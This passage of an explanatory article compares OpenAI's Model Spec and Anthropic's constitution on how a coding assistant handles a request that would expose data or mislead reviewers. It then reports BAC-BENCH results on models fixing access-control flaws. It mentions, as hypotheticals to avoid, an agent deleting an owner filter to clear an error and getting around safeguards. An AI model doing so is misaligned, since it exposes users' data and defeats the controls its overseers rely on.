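OpenAI tells its models that they may politely push back on a user's poor decision but should respect the final choice. They should refuse if the user reveals an illicit aim, but shouldn't question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. An assistant can still ask "Should these users see these invoices?" because the answer determines what to build, but "Are you allowed to ask for this?" comes closer to breaking the rule. OpenAI also tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law, so an assistant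 that declined the hidden export shouldn't email the reviewers about it on its own initiative.

These rules don't clearly determine how an assistant should handle the hidden export. Misleading one's own reviewers may break company policy without being illicit as OpenAI uses the term, and the *Model Spec*'s privacy section mostly covers models revealing personal information in their answers.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules. It asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within its permissions, being honest about what it did, and raising concerns while respecting the user's decision. It also includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a user's behalf, which fits the hidden export better than anything in OpenAI's rules.

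The constitution also says that an agent stuck on a task should be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should report that it can't finish rather than get around the safeguard. An agent that followed this advice wouldn't delete an owner filter just to clear an error. Anthropic thinks the moment before a destructive action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Exposing data doesn't destroy anything, but it is just as hard to undo, because nobody can make the people who saw the data forget it.

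Neither document guarantees how a model behaves, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on side effects.

### Whether a narrower change is realistic

Anthropic also lets Claude suggest a safer way to reach the user's goal, but not quietly do something other than what the user asked for. Offering a narrower change only helps if the assistant can write one that works. The best evidence on this comes from the repair benchmark BAC-BENCH, in which Liu and colleagues asked models to fix 46 real access-control vulnerabilities in six web applications.

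A fix counted only if it blocked the known attack and kept legitimate access working. To test for unauthorized reading, the researchers put a unique, unguessable string in the victim's record and checked whether it appeared in the attacker's response. To test for unauthorized changes, they checked whether the attacker's string had reached the database. They tested legitimate access the same way, using an authorized user.

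| How the model worked | Share of vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| One answer, given only the files that the official fix changed (average of eight models) | 37.68% |
| Could also retry when its edit didn't fit the code | 51.18% |
| Could also browse the whole project | 66.03% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 76.81% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.99% |

The first figure understates how well the models understand access control, because 37.5% of their edits had formatting mistakes and were never tested. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 30.43% to 75.36% once it could retry and browse, almost matching its score in Claude Code.

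Browsing helps because the meaning of a check is often defined in another file. In XWiki, a program for building wikis, one model tried to stop people from reactivating disabled accounts. Its check did nothing because it looked for a property called `disabled`, while XWiki records the state in a property called `active`. The definition was in a file the model hadn't received.

Across all the setups, 2,735 of the models' fixes could be applied and built. Their test results were:

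| | Legitimate access works | Legitimate access fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked | 1,925 (70.4%) | 169 (6.2%) |
| Attack still works | 588 (21.5%) | 53 (1.9%) |

In 6.2% of cases, the fix stopped the attack but locked out someone who should have had access. Fixes left the hole open more than three times as often. The true rate of such lockouts is probably somewhat higher, because the tests tried only some of the legitimate uses.

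Human developers make both mistakes. In tests of 46 official fixes, two left the attack working, two broke legitimate access, and one did both. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, a fix meant to keep receptionists out of prescriptions also locked out doctors, because it checked for a permission called `prescriptions` when the system called it `rx`. The developers corrected it the day after a user complained. Another OpenEMR fix denied patients access to whichever appointment came first in their list, and that error lasted nearly two years.

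The models put the check in the wrong place in only 6.0% of the 2,735 fixes, but 23.4% of the fixes had a wrong or incomplete rule for who should get access. With Claude Code, that rate was still 14.3%. A developer can help with the rule if the assistant first asks which users should see the invoices, so that it doesn't have to guess.

The benchmark is easier than everyday requests in one way and probably harder in another. It gave models a description of the flaw and the steps of the attack, whereas a developer who wants an error to go away provides neither. But the invoice endpoint already has a working filter, and adding one exception to it should be easier than inventing a missing rule.

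An assistant could also test the narrower change the way the benchmark does before offering it. It could put one string in an invoice that the new user should see and another in an invoice that they shouldn't, then request both invoices as that user. The responses should contain only the first string.
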